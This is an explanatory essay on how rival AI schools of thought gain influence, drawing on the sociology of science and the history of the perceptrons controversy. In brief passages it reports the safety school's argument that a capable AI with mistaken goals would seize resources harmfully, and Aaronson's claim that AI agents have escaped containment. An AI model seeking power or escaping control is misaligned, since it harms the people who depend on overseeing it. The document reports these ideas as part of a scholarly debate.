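# How rival schools of thought about AI win over researchers, founders and funders

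## The rival schools and what it means for one to gain influence

People who build, study, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of technology it is and which of its effects matter most. The disagreements tend to be between groups of people who read the same authors, go to the same conferences and apply to the same funders. Such a group is a school of thought, whose members share a view on both questions and work, publish or campaign on that basis. Four schools have shaped much of the public argument since about 2022: the AI safety school, the AI ethics school, accelerationism and the normal-technology view.

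An open letter in March 2023 made one of the divisions clear. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also work to reduce harm from AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts their objection that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded harm the industry was already doing.

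### The four schools

Members of the AI safety school prioritise catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lays out the usual argument. As AI systems become more capable, they will also become more agentic, pursuing longer-range goals without human supervision. Training instils goals imprecisely, and some systems have already learned goals that their designers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather resources in ways that harm people. People in this school work at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, post on the AI Alignment Forum, and staff safety teams inside AI companies. Their largest philanthropic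 funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The school also has company money behind it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $40 million from the AI developer Anthropic to a political non-profit that wants binding rules for the leading laboratories.

The AI ethics school gives priority to harms that people already suffer. Its members point to hiring, credit and policing software that treats some groups worse than others, to surveillance, and to the power that a few companies hold over the technology. They believe these harms grow out of existing prejudice and inequality, which AI systems reproduce and enlarge, so technical fixes alone will not remove them. They also believe the people who build a system should answer for what it does. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to older research on the social effects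 of algorithms and singles out the field's attention to the communities that bear the harm. The school's best-known venues are the academic conferences FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). Universities employ many of its researchers, and foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have helped fund independent institutes.

Accelerationists hold that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that most attempts to slow it do harm. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto quoted by Fortune (2023), because AI could have prevented some deaths. The name comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that a pseudonymous Twitter user announced in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, begins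 with the claim, drawn from physics, that life arose because matter rearranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings. On policy, supporters argue that regulation protects large incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should replace a patchwork of American state laws. The school is more common in venture capital firms, start-ups and social media than in research institutes. According to Gage, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, partners in the firm a16z, gave $25 million each to the school's main election network, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Gage calls this faction the "Tech Right", and not all of its donors would call themselves accelerationists.

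The normal-technology view is the youngest of the four. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean trivial. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limit. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, and did so only once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line. If AI follows the same course, its large effects will take decades, and people can keep control of it with ordinary regulation and with resilience, the capacity to adapt to unforeseen harms. The school is based in universities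 and policy institutes and has the usual academic funding. Columbia University and the Knight Foundation, for example, set up the institute that published the essay.

The schools disagree largely about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will make uncontrollable agents possible. Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI ethics think this is negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that keeping control does not "even seem particularly hard". The schools also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues describe safety research as mainly utilitarian, aiming to benefit the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics research as giving extra weight to the worst off. An accelerationist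 may accept that AI carries some risk of disaster and still think that waiting would do more harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of reading evidence, each of which supports the rest. They learned this in discussion with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. The team kept pressing them for a concrete picture of 2035 or 2045 and took the lack of one as a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the team's worldview.

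### People who do not fit

Few people fit these portraits exactly. Bristow and colleagues argue against sorting everyone into "Ethics" and "Alignment" (their label for the safety school), which they regard as stereotypes. They found that people on both sides support many of the same policies and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously. They also list identities that neither label covers, including open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and supporters of "d/acc", a variant of accelerationism that favours defensive technologies. Both the political left and the right include people who worry about uncontrollable AI and people who are indifferent to it.

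Others who have tried to map the field had the same trouble. Gage needed six factions to describe American AI politics in November 2026, including two populist ones. Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers, avoided the two familiar labels and asked whether their work was mainly technical, sociotechnical, about governance or normative. Mixed positions are common too. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy but rejects their premise. Its author argues that the West cannot safely slow its defences because AI is *not* normal. People also move between schools during their careers, and many who work on AI belong to none.

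### Effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalists

Outsiders often confuse these three with one another and with AI safety. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It was an early source of money and staff for AI safety, but many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and have nothing to do with AI.

Longtermism is the moral view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and a person can hold it without joining anything. Bristow and colleagues describe it more loosely, as the view that a human alive in the far future should count equally with one alive today. The looser version is much easier to accept. Making the long-term future a priority requires two further claims, that a great many people may live in the future and that action now can predictably change how their lives go.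 A critic can accept that future people count equally and still deny either claim.

The rationalists are the community around the forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason better and have long worried about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the forum, wrote at length on both subjects. An interest in sound reasoning does not commit rationalists to altruism, however, and an effective altruist need not be a longtermist.

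Concern about extinction does not depend on any of the three movements either. A one per cent chance of an event that kills all of the roughly eight billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. The safety field does have social ties to the movements, though, and scholars have criticised these ties for making it ideologically uniform and closed to outsiders. Bo and colleagues say the field has responded to such criticism by widening to include technical work on governance and the study of whole systems in use. Some critics go further and group the three with transhumanism and other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, arguing that a shared ideology undermines the whole agenda. Defenders reply that the acronym lumps distinct ideas together, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

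### A contested name

"AI safety" also has a wider meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats it as a branch of safety engineering that uses that discipline's methods to identify hazards and estimate risks.

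The choice of conception affects whose work counts as AI safety research. A study of racial bias in a hiring tool counts under the Safety Conception but is marginal or excluded under the Catastrophic Conception. A philosophical argument that superintelligent systems would seek power counts under both, but not under the Engineering Conception, because it uses no engineering method. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the Safety Conception and find that many researchers profess it but apply the Catastrophic Conception in practice.

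Laws differ in the same way. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counts discrimination as a safety problem, with California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed mainly at mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets different communities work together without agreeing on a definition. This makes coalitions easier to form, but anyone who counts safety papers, grants or jobs has to choose a definition first. The definition also affects whom governments consult as experts, so each school has a reason to contest it. Unless otherwise stated, "the AI safety school" below means the community that puts catastrophic and existential risk first.

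### Four kinds of influence

A school can be "winning" in several senses. It may have gained adherents. It may have gained money through grants, investment or political donations. Its members may have gained government posts, company board seats, professorships or legislative seats. Or it may have gained control of the research agenda, so that its questions and standards of evidence shape what others in the field work on, including people who reject its conclusions.

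A school can gain one kind of influence without another, such as money without posts. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, the accelerationists' network, Leading the Future, had ample money but lost all three of the competitive general-election races it picked, and ended with more than $20 million unspent, according to Gage. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise found that well-funded groups on that side struggled to turn spending into victories. These losses tell us little about the number of adherents, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year and many things besides AI influenced voters.

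### Four explanations for a school's growth

Suppose the share of people at a laboratory who worry about extinction from AI doubles in five years. Members of any school prefer to explain such growth by persuasion, meaning that people heard the argument, weighed it and changed their minds. To show this, a researcher needs the opinions of the same people before and after they heard the argument, and ideally a comparison group that did not hear it. A large readership is not enough evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay "AI as Normal Technology" became the most influential thing either had done, and people in charge of AI strategy in various industries took to it. But they report that these readers already thought along the same lines and had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype. The essay influenced them by giving them a framework and some confidence, not by changing their minds.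 A good label can also help. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, praised "AI as normal technology" as a catchphrase fit for a bumper sticker.

Selection can raise the share of a group who hold a view without anyone changing their mind. If 30 people in a group of 100 think AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and 50 of the other 70 leave, the share of believers rises from 30 to 60 per cent. Recruitment has the same effect when a course or job advertisement appeals mostly to people who already agree. Critics in AI ethics make this kind of charge when they describe the safety community as a small circle from similar universities and backgrounds. But selection can occur in any school, and a uniform membership is only weak evidence of it, because successful persuasion also makes a group uniform.

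Schools also gain influence through resources and incentives. People may adopt a view, or profess it, because their jobs and status depend on it. Money can also make a school look larger without changing anyone's mind, by letting existing believers work full time. Bristow and colleagues list ways in which talk of existential risk may serve AI companies: it makes their products sound powerful, attracts staff and investors, and may invite rules that small competitors cannot afford. Investors in AI firms also stand to gain if accelerationists prevail. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's old impulses. Academics respond to rewards too. After their essay's success, Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter, turned their attention to the essay's theme and began a book. An incentive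 to hold a belief does not make the belief false, nor does it show that anyone holds the belief for that reason.

The remaining explanation is that events changed what it was reasonable to believe. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago most of his colleagues thought an AI takeover in their lifetimes was a fantasy. Many of them said that clear warnings would come first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. By September 2026 both had happened, and *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that the time the sceptics had set for alarm has arrived. If events drive a school's growth, opinion should shift soon after them, including among people who had no contact with the school's recruiters or funders.

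Even so, people interpret the same event differently. Interest in the normal-technology essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed many users. Its authors found this strange, because their thesis concerns the pace of adoption and would hold even if capabilities kept advancing quickly. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* quotes Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied AI since 2017, as saying that he has always been surrounded by people who put human-level AI two years away. He took their failed forecasts as a reason to move towards the view that AI will spread slowly.

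## Sociological theories of how schools of thought grow

Persuasion, selection, incentives and events can each explain why a particular person joins a school. Sociologists have also asked why some groups with a new idea become established in their field while others, whose ideas looked just as good at the time, fade away. The theory that best fits the AI schools is Scott Frickel and Neil Gross's *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2005.

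### What makes an intellectual movement succeed

Frickel and Gross define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme, or a "project for thought", against resistance from others in the field. The resistance is essential, because people whose ideas nobody opposes are doing ordinary research and don't need a movement. Members who want to change how a field works also want to change who gets its jobs, money and attention, so Frickel and Gross consider every movement political.

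The AI schools fit this definition to different degrees. Safety and ethics researchers both have research programmes and ask the rest of the field to work differently. The normal-technology view meets resistance in AI laboratories but probably much less among economic historians, so whether it counts as a movement depends on the field. Accelerationists fit the definition least well, because they mostly want to change policy and investment.

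Frickel and Gross drew four propositions from case studies, including cases of movements that failed. The propositions are claims about what makes a movement more or less likely to emerge or succeed, as the philosopher Daniel Little explains in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (Understanding Society, 2014). A single exception therefore does not refute them.

**Complaints by high-status insiders.** A movement is more likely to emerge when respected people in a field object to its central tendencies. Breaking with the mainstream is risky, and established scholars are best able to take that risk. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, gives the example of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the theorist Talcott Parsons led to ethnomethodology, a new branch of sociology. Newcomers can also have grievances. Women and African-American scholars who entered urban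 studies in the 1960s found that the prevailing wisdom did not match their own experience.

If this is right, respected researchers with a complaint about AI should be present when a school starts, before funding and courses arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to their own field's forecasts, fit this pattern well, but Yudkowsky fits it badly because he had no university post when he began writing about AI risk. A defender could reply that the safety movement proper began only when established scientists took up the complaint, but would then need an independent way to date its start. It would be stronger evidence against the proposition if eminent people complained just as often in areas where no movement followed.

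Once a movement exists, its success depends partly on access to money, jobs, prestige, places to publish and rare equipment. In AI research, the rare equipment is computing power and the newest models. Companies control both, which should favour schools with members inside those companies. A school should therefore grow after it gains funding and posts, and stall when it loses them. A school that grew fast while poor, or stayed small while rich, would be evidence against this theory. Growth after funding is only weak evidence for it, however, because funders like to back schools that are already growing. A funder's bankruptcy for reasons unrelated to AI would be a better test. If the school's membership and output then carried on as before, the funding was probably a result of its growth rather than the cause.

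**Local settings where members meet recruits.** Frickel and Gross borrowed the term "micromobilisation context" from research on protest movements for a place where members have sustained contact with people who might join, such as a laboratory, a university department, a conference or a research retreat. If two universities admit similar students but only one has an active AI safety reading group, that university should produce more safety researchers, including some who had no interest in the subject when they arrived. The same should hold for a workshop on algorithmic fairness or a house full of accelerationist founders. If recruits turned up just as often in places with no such group, having met the ideas in books or online, that would count against the proposition. Selection can mislead here too, since students who already care about a subject tend to start the reading groups.

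**Framing that fits the audience.** Members have to present their ideas in ways that resonate with the concerns of people in the field. Frickel and Gross emphasize intellectual identity, a scholar's sense of what kind of thinker he or she is. An engineer may take up AI risk as a reliability problem but ignore it as a thesis about humanity's long-term future, while a moral philosopher may do the opposite. The proposition becomes true by definition if any message that spread is called "resonant". To test it, a researcher has to measure the audience's concerns beforehand or show different versions of a message to comparable people. If every version did equally well, framing would not explain the message's success.

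The AI safety school has taken a practical interest in this research. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed Frickel for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and asked who might use it. Frickel named academics who want to change the direction of their field, and added that the common belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. In Frickel's account, new ideas are "necessary but insufficient", and the ones that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances.

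Frickel also said that the theory was still being developed as a guide to action. Most of the evidence comes from case studies of single movements, which cannot show what holds for movements in general. Frickel wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries, including fields that produce no movements. Little objects to the name "general theory" because Frickel and Gross list favourable conditions but give few details of how particular institutions and networks changed a field. The propositions are therefore more useful for deciding what to look for in an AI school's history than for forecasting which school will win.

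### Experts and the governments that consult them

Frickel and Gross focus mainly on success inside a field. A school can also gain influence by advising governments. Haas (1992) examines this route in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on how states coordinate policy. Haas describes an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem they work on, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project to which they apply their skills.

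Such a community can gain influence when officials face an unfamiliar problem, especially after a shock, and are unsure what their own interests are, let alone which policy would serve them. They turn to specialists, whose explanation of the causes narrows the options. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their view of the problem becomes routine. Haas's contributors traced this process in arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer. They also found that experts on the post-war economic settlement got their way only on matters removed from everyday politics.

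*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has several of the features Haas describes. It gives a shared account of causes, in which competition tempts developers to cut corners and some prominent incidents of the past year were of kinds that researchers had predicted and had known for years how to mitigate. It also has a policy project, asking policymakers to help scientists as well as take their advice. A joint statement is weaker evidence of shared standards of proof, since people can agree on research priorities but disagree about what would count as a good result.

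According to Haas, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the whaling case, this distinguished the biologists who studied whales from both the whaling industry and the environmental lobby. The same test could be applied to any of the AI schools, but it requires agreement on which findings are damaging, which the schools rarely reach.

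Haas also distinguishes an epistemic community from a profession. Economists are a profession, while Keynesians may form an epistemic community because they share aims as well as methods. By the same reasoning, machine-learning researchers are a profession, and a school among them may be an epistemic community. A 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues applied the term to the AI safety community, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites that study for its warning about intellectual monoculture. The concept has developed less than its popularity suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research since 1992 had focused narrowly on groups of scientists, one case at a time.

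### Drawing the line around real science

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists influence who counts as an expert when officials seek advice. In public, scientists pick out certain features of science and use them to distinguish it from a rival activity. Gieryn called this boundary work.

Advocates of a field emphasize different features of it against different rivals. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted public support for science. But the Church had authority over education and explanations of nature, and many Britons thought engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs without much help from scientists. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, and as abstract and pure when he contrasted it with engineering.

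Gieryn found that scientists use boundary work for three purposes. The first is to extend their authority into territory another group claims, as Tyndall did. The second is to shut out rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudoscientists, as Edinburgh anatomists did to the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the skull. The third is to protect their independence. In 1982, when US officials feared that scientific communication was helping the Soviet military, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued against government controls on it. The panel separated basic university research from technology to avoid the controls, but blurred the line when it reminded legislators how much technology owed to basic research.

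The Wikipedia article on AI safety contains a similar shift. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that it defines the field broadly, as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and then says that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. The broad definition brings many allies into the field, and the narrower description then puts one school's priorities at its centre. This matters because, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the division between ethics and safety researchers affects research funding, access to the latest models and public policy.

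Science is both pure and applied, so Tyndall was choosing among true descriptions, and Gieryn does not accuse anyone of bad faith. Likewise, someone who presents AI safety as a technical discipline, or AI ethics as the study of real rather than speculative harm, may sincerely believe the description and also benefit from it.

Gieryn expected to find the same rhetoric between specialties within a science. The perceptrons controversy of the 1960s, over the limits of early neural networks, is a possible case in AI. But rivals need not always defend a boundary. Bo and colleagues cite work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh on how ethics and safety researchers deal with each other. Some confront the other side, some ignore it, some work separately alongside it, and some try to connect the two sides while remaining critical.

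### Promises about the future

Much of the argument about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so their supporters have to attract money with promises instead of working systems. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) suggests that researchers study how people use forecasts to raise resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, instead of making forecasts themselves. Sociologists in this field call expectations "performative" because they help to bring about what they describe. *Promises, promises, promises* (Making Science Public, 2017) explains that a vision of the future leads people to act now, for example by investing, and that their actions bring that future closer.

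Promises can also hurt the people who make them. Joly and Le Renard (2021) note that a technology can take decades to arrive, so its backers are tempted to oversell it to keep their audiences convinced. When the wait drags on, the hype turns into disappointment. Brown and Michael describe this pattern in research on transplanting animal organs into people, and add that failed expectations have sometimes badly damaged the reputation of whole professions.

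A forecast that superintelligence is only a few years away, like the scenario in *AI 2027*, can help two opposed AI schools at once. An investor may take it as a reason to fund AI companies now, and a donor as a reason to fund safety research now. People who see AI as a normal technology cannot offer either of them a deadline. If the sociologists of expectations are right, funding for both safety and acceleration should rise when short forecasts gain credibility, even before the technology changes. If funding followed only demonstrated results, expectations would matter much less than these sociologists think.

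Brown and Michael also looked at how people use their memories of old forecasts. Ding cites failed forecasts of imminent human-level AI, while Aaronson cites sceptics who named warning signs that later appeared. Each has chosen a different part of the record. Judging how well forecasters have done requires counting both the predictions that came true and those that failed, including predictions that progress would be slow.

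### The origin of a belief and its truth

A group can do everything these theories recommend and still be wrong. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel gives the example of climate change. People who denied it organised first and succeeded in blocking policy. Climate scientists then produced more data, but they also organised better. Frickel could describe both sides in the same terms because the theory concerns how views spread, not which view is correct.

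David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, set out a "strong programme" for the subject in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He asked sociologists to look for the causes of beliefs, to explain both true and false ones, to use the same types of cause for each, and to accept that their own theories can be explained in the same way. The third requirement, called the symmetry principle, is a rule of method. Freedman (2005) describes the programme as a purely descriptive attempt to explain why people hold the beliefs they do.

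Applied to AI, the principle rules out the common habit of explaining the growth of one's own school by its arguments and that of a rival school by its money. Anyone who asks who paid for AI safety research should also ask who paid for accelerationist campaigns, AI ethics institutes and the publication of the normal-technology essay. Similarly, those who think evidence persuaded the members of one school should check whether it also persuaded the members of the others.

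Critics reply that evidence is itself a cause of belief. A chemist may accept a result because of an experiment and earlier beliefs about how such experiments work, so an explanation that mentions only the chemist's employer leaves out the main cause. Rational Realm, summarising the philosopher John Losee, says that strong-programme theorists sometimes overlook these earlier beliefs. The objection is sound against anyone who looks only at social causes, but Bloor did not go that far. A passage quoted in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* describes other causes working together with social ones.

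Part of the dispute comes from confusing the distinction between true and false beliefs with the distinction between rational and irrational ones. True and false beliefs can easily have the same type of cause. Two researchers may run the same careful test and both believe what their evidence supports, but one may be wrong because of an unlucky sample. Rational and irrational beliefs are harder to treat alike. If one researcher believes a result because of the data and another because a job depends on it, the causes seem to be of different types, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whom to trust. A sensible version of symmetry counts evidence as a possible cause of belief and checks for it in every school.

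Tracing a view to its funders does not refute it. Safety funders have paid people who argue that advanced AI could escape human control, and accelerationist donors have paid people who deny it. If funding made a claim false, both claims would be false, which is impossible because one is the denial of the other. Donors may support a view because they find it useful, convincing, or both, but their motives do not change what AI systems will do.

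Funding can still affect how much an expert's endorsement should count. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. A listener who started at even odds should think the claim 80 per cent likely after the endorsement. If the expert's salary depended on endorsing the claim, and the figures were 95 and 90 per cent instead, the listener should think it only about 51 per cent likely. The salary makes the endorsement much weaker evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

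An expert's opinion counts for less if the expert would have said the same thing had the evidence pointed the other way. A grant is less likely to explain a view the researcher already held for years than one adopted afterwards, but a funder who picks only researchers with that view can still make it look more widely held than it is. Agreement also counts for less when it has a single source. If a hundred people learned an argument from the same course and none has checked it, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to a hundred. A funder can also distort a whole literature without corrupting any one study, by paying only for research on questions whose answers are likely to be welcome.

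A belief is sometimes more credible because of where it comes from. Haas mentions atmospheric scientists who kept to their scientific beliefs against the immediate economic needs of their employer, a company with an interest in the ozone question. Haas concludes that expert advice always reflects some social conditioning, but that this conditioning differs between experts and later study can correct the distortions. The AI equivalent would be a warning from someone whose employer loses money because of it. Such cases are hard to identify with confidence, because critics suspect that talk of catastrophic risk also makes AI companies' products sound powerful.

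The origin of an argument or experiment matters much less when outsiders can check it. A mathematical proof, for example, is equally good whoever paid for it. Forecasts about AI systems that do not exist yet, whether of catastrophe, abundance or slow change, rest heavily on judgement, so listeners have more reason to ask where they came from. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that safety researchers make their research materials public, so that people outside the community can challenge its claims without trusting its members.

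## The earlier contest between symbolic AI and neural networks

Sociological theories about AI are easier to check against the contest between symbolic AI and neural networks because its outcome is known. From the 1950s the two schools disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine. The symbolic school almost drove neural network research out of the field, but decades later the neural network researchers came back and won. Historians can trace who had the money, machines and arguments at each stage, and compare what people said at the time with what they said once they knew the result. But the case can't show how often an unpopular school turns out to be right, because people study this contest knowing that neural networks came back, and few write about neglected programmes that never recovered.

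### Rules and examples

Symbolic AI researchers wrote knowledge into their programs by hand, as symbols that stood for things and rules for manipulating those symbols. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, had 600 if-then rules, and a reader could follow its reasoning line by line.

A neural network has simple units joined by connections instead of such rules. Each connection has a strength, or weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights when it gives a wrong answer. What it learns is spread across the weights and is hard to read.

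The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the best-known early network, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. In a 1958 demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. Rosenblatt told reporters that later versions would recognise people and call out their names. But Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the machine judged similarity by how much images overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size.

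### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI at MIT, had gone to school with Rosenblatt and argued with him at conferences. In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a study of what such machines could not do.

The simplest example is the "exclusive or" of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single unit has weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, and gives 1 when its total exceeds *t*. To compute exclusive-or it must meet four conditions:

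- With both inputs off, the answer is 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only the first input on, the answer is 1, so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second input on, the answer is 1, so *b* > *t*.
- With both inputs on, the answer is 0, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The second and third conditions together give *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so longer training cannot help.

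An extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. The two inputs also connect directly to the output, each with a weight of 1. The output's total is therefore 0 with both inputs off, 1 with only one on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 with both on, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in every case.

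Minsky and Papert's theorems covered perceptrons with many more than two inputs. These perceptrons had one layer of adjustable weights, fed by detectors that each took input from part of a picture. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one detector covers the whole picture. Exclusive-or is the two-point version of this task. The perceptron can tell whether a figure is all in one piece only if some detector covers more and more points as the picture grows. An ordinary computer program does both tasks easily.

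These results are correct, but they don't cover networks with adjustable hidden layers. Researchers in the 1960s knew that hidden units made a network more powerful, but did not know how to train them. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to many layers was "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Many readers took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, blamed a culture that wanted one universal mechanism for intelligence. He thought this made it almost inevitable that AI would "appropriate our work as proof that neural nets were universally bad".

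### How the neural network researchers lost

Olazaran wrote his thesis at Edinburgh, where Bloor's strong programme began. He used published papers, press reports and letters, and in 1989 interviewed people from both sides, including Minsky and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research, which had funded Rosenblatt. He could not interview Rosenblatt, the leader of the losing side, who had died in 1971.

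Neural network research was already losing people and funding before *Perceptrons*, the book blamed for ending it, appeared in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had already moved from neural networks to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural machine in 1966 and switched to a symbolic robotics project. Marvin Denicoff, a Navy official, said Frank Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants "well before" the book appeared. However, the book's main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s and may have hurt the field somewhat before publication.

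Money mattered to the people involved. Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the work and said that he and Minsky were driven partly by seeing funds go to misleading applications. The symbolic school had a much richer patron. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) report in *Neurons Spike Back* that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI research money from the Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, between 1964 and 1974. By Denicoff's account, ARPA could give a project hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, while the Navy office could give about $40,000 or $50,000.

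It is unclear whether more money would have saved the perceptron. Denicoff thought money was "too easy an answer", and Marshall Yovits, the other official, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the components of the day. Both had worked for the agency that declined to pay for one, so they had some motive to think this. But Rosenblatt's allies also admitted that work on networks with more layers was difficult.

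David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, answered Minsky and Papert's book in 1970. He argued that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception need not do so either. He also said perceptron researchers had taken the single-layer machine as a "temporary handhold", whereas Minsky and Papert treated it as the final structure. Olazaran concludes that the theorems did not force anyone to abandon neural networks, and that the symbolic school won because it had secured stronger support, which included funders and the digital computer.

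Olazaran is right about the theorems but goes too far when he argues that technical superiority can never be the cause of a controversy because it is the outcome. His own interviews and documents suggest that the missing training method, which researchers had been stuck on for years, helped to drive them away.

### The official history

After neural networks lost the contest, the usual story was that Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress was impossible. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that this story resulted from the symbolic school's rise and helped to legitimise it. In 1976, for example, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the school's founders, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. The reasoning was partly circular, because lack of funding was one reason rivals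 were scarce.

The participants described the contest differently depending on which side was ahead. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". By 1988, when neural networks were returning, Papert was stressing that more than half of the book was "pro-perceptron" findings. Now that neural networks have won, O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" passage "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology", though it was a guess that Minsky and Papert had invited others to disprove.

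Symbolic AI went on to boom in the 1980s, although people also blame the book for an "AI winter", which Triple Ampersand (2020) describes as a decade and a half without AI research. Symbolic AI had its own winter in the early 1970s, which Cardon and colleagues attribute to broken promises about translating Russian and building military robots.

### Neural networks return

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a way to train hidden layers. A program measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the network to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Others had found versions of the method earlier, including Paul Werbos in 1974. According to Olazaran, Werbos met resistance to using it on neural networks. So a solution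 to the perceptron's main technical problem went largely unused for about twelve years.

Early results left room for doubt. One network with a hidden layer learned exclusive-or only after 2,232 training cycles. Papert remarked that sceptics could reply "But barely" to believers who took this as proof that neural networks were alive.

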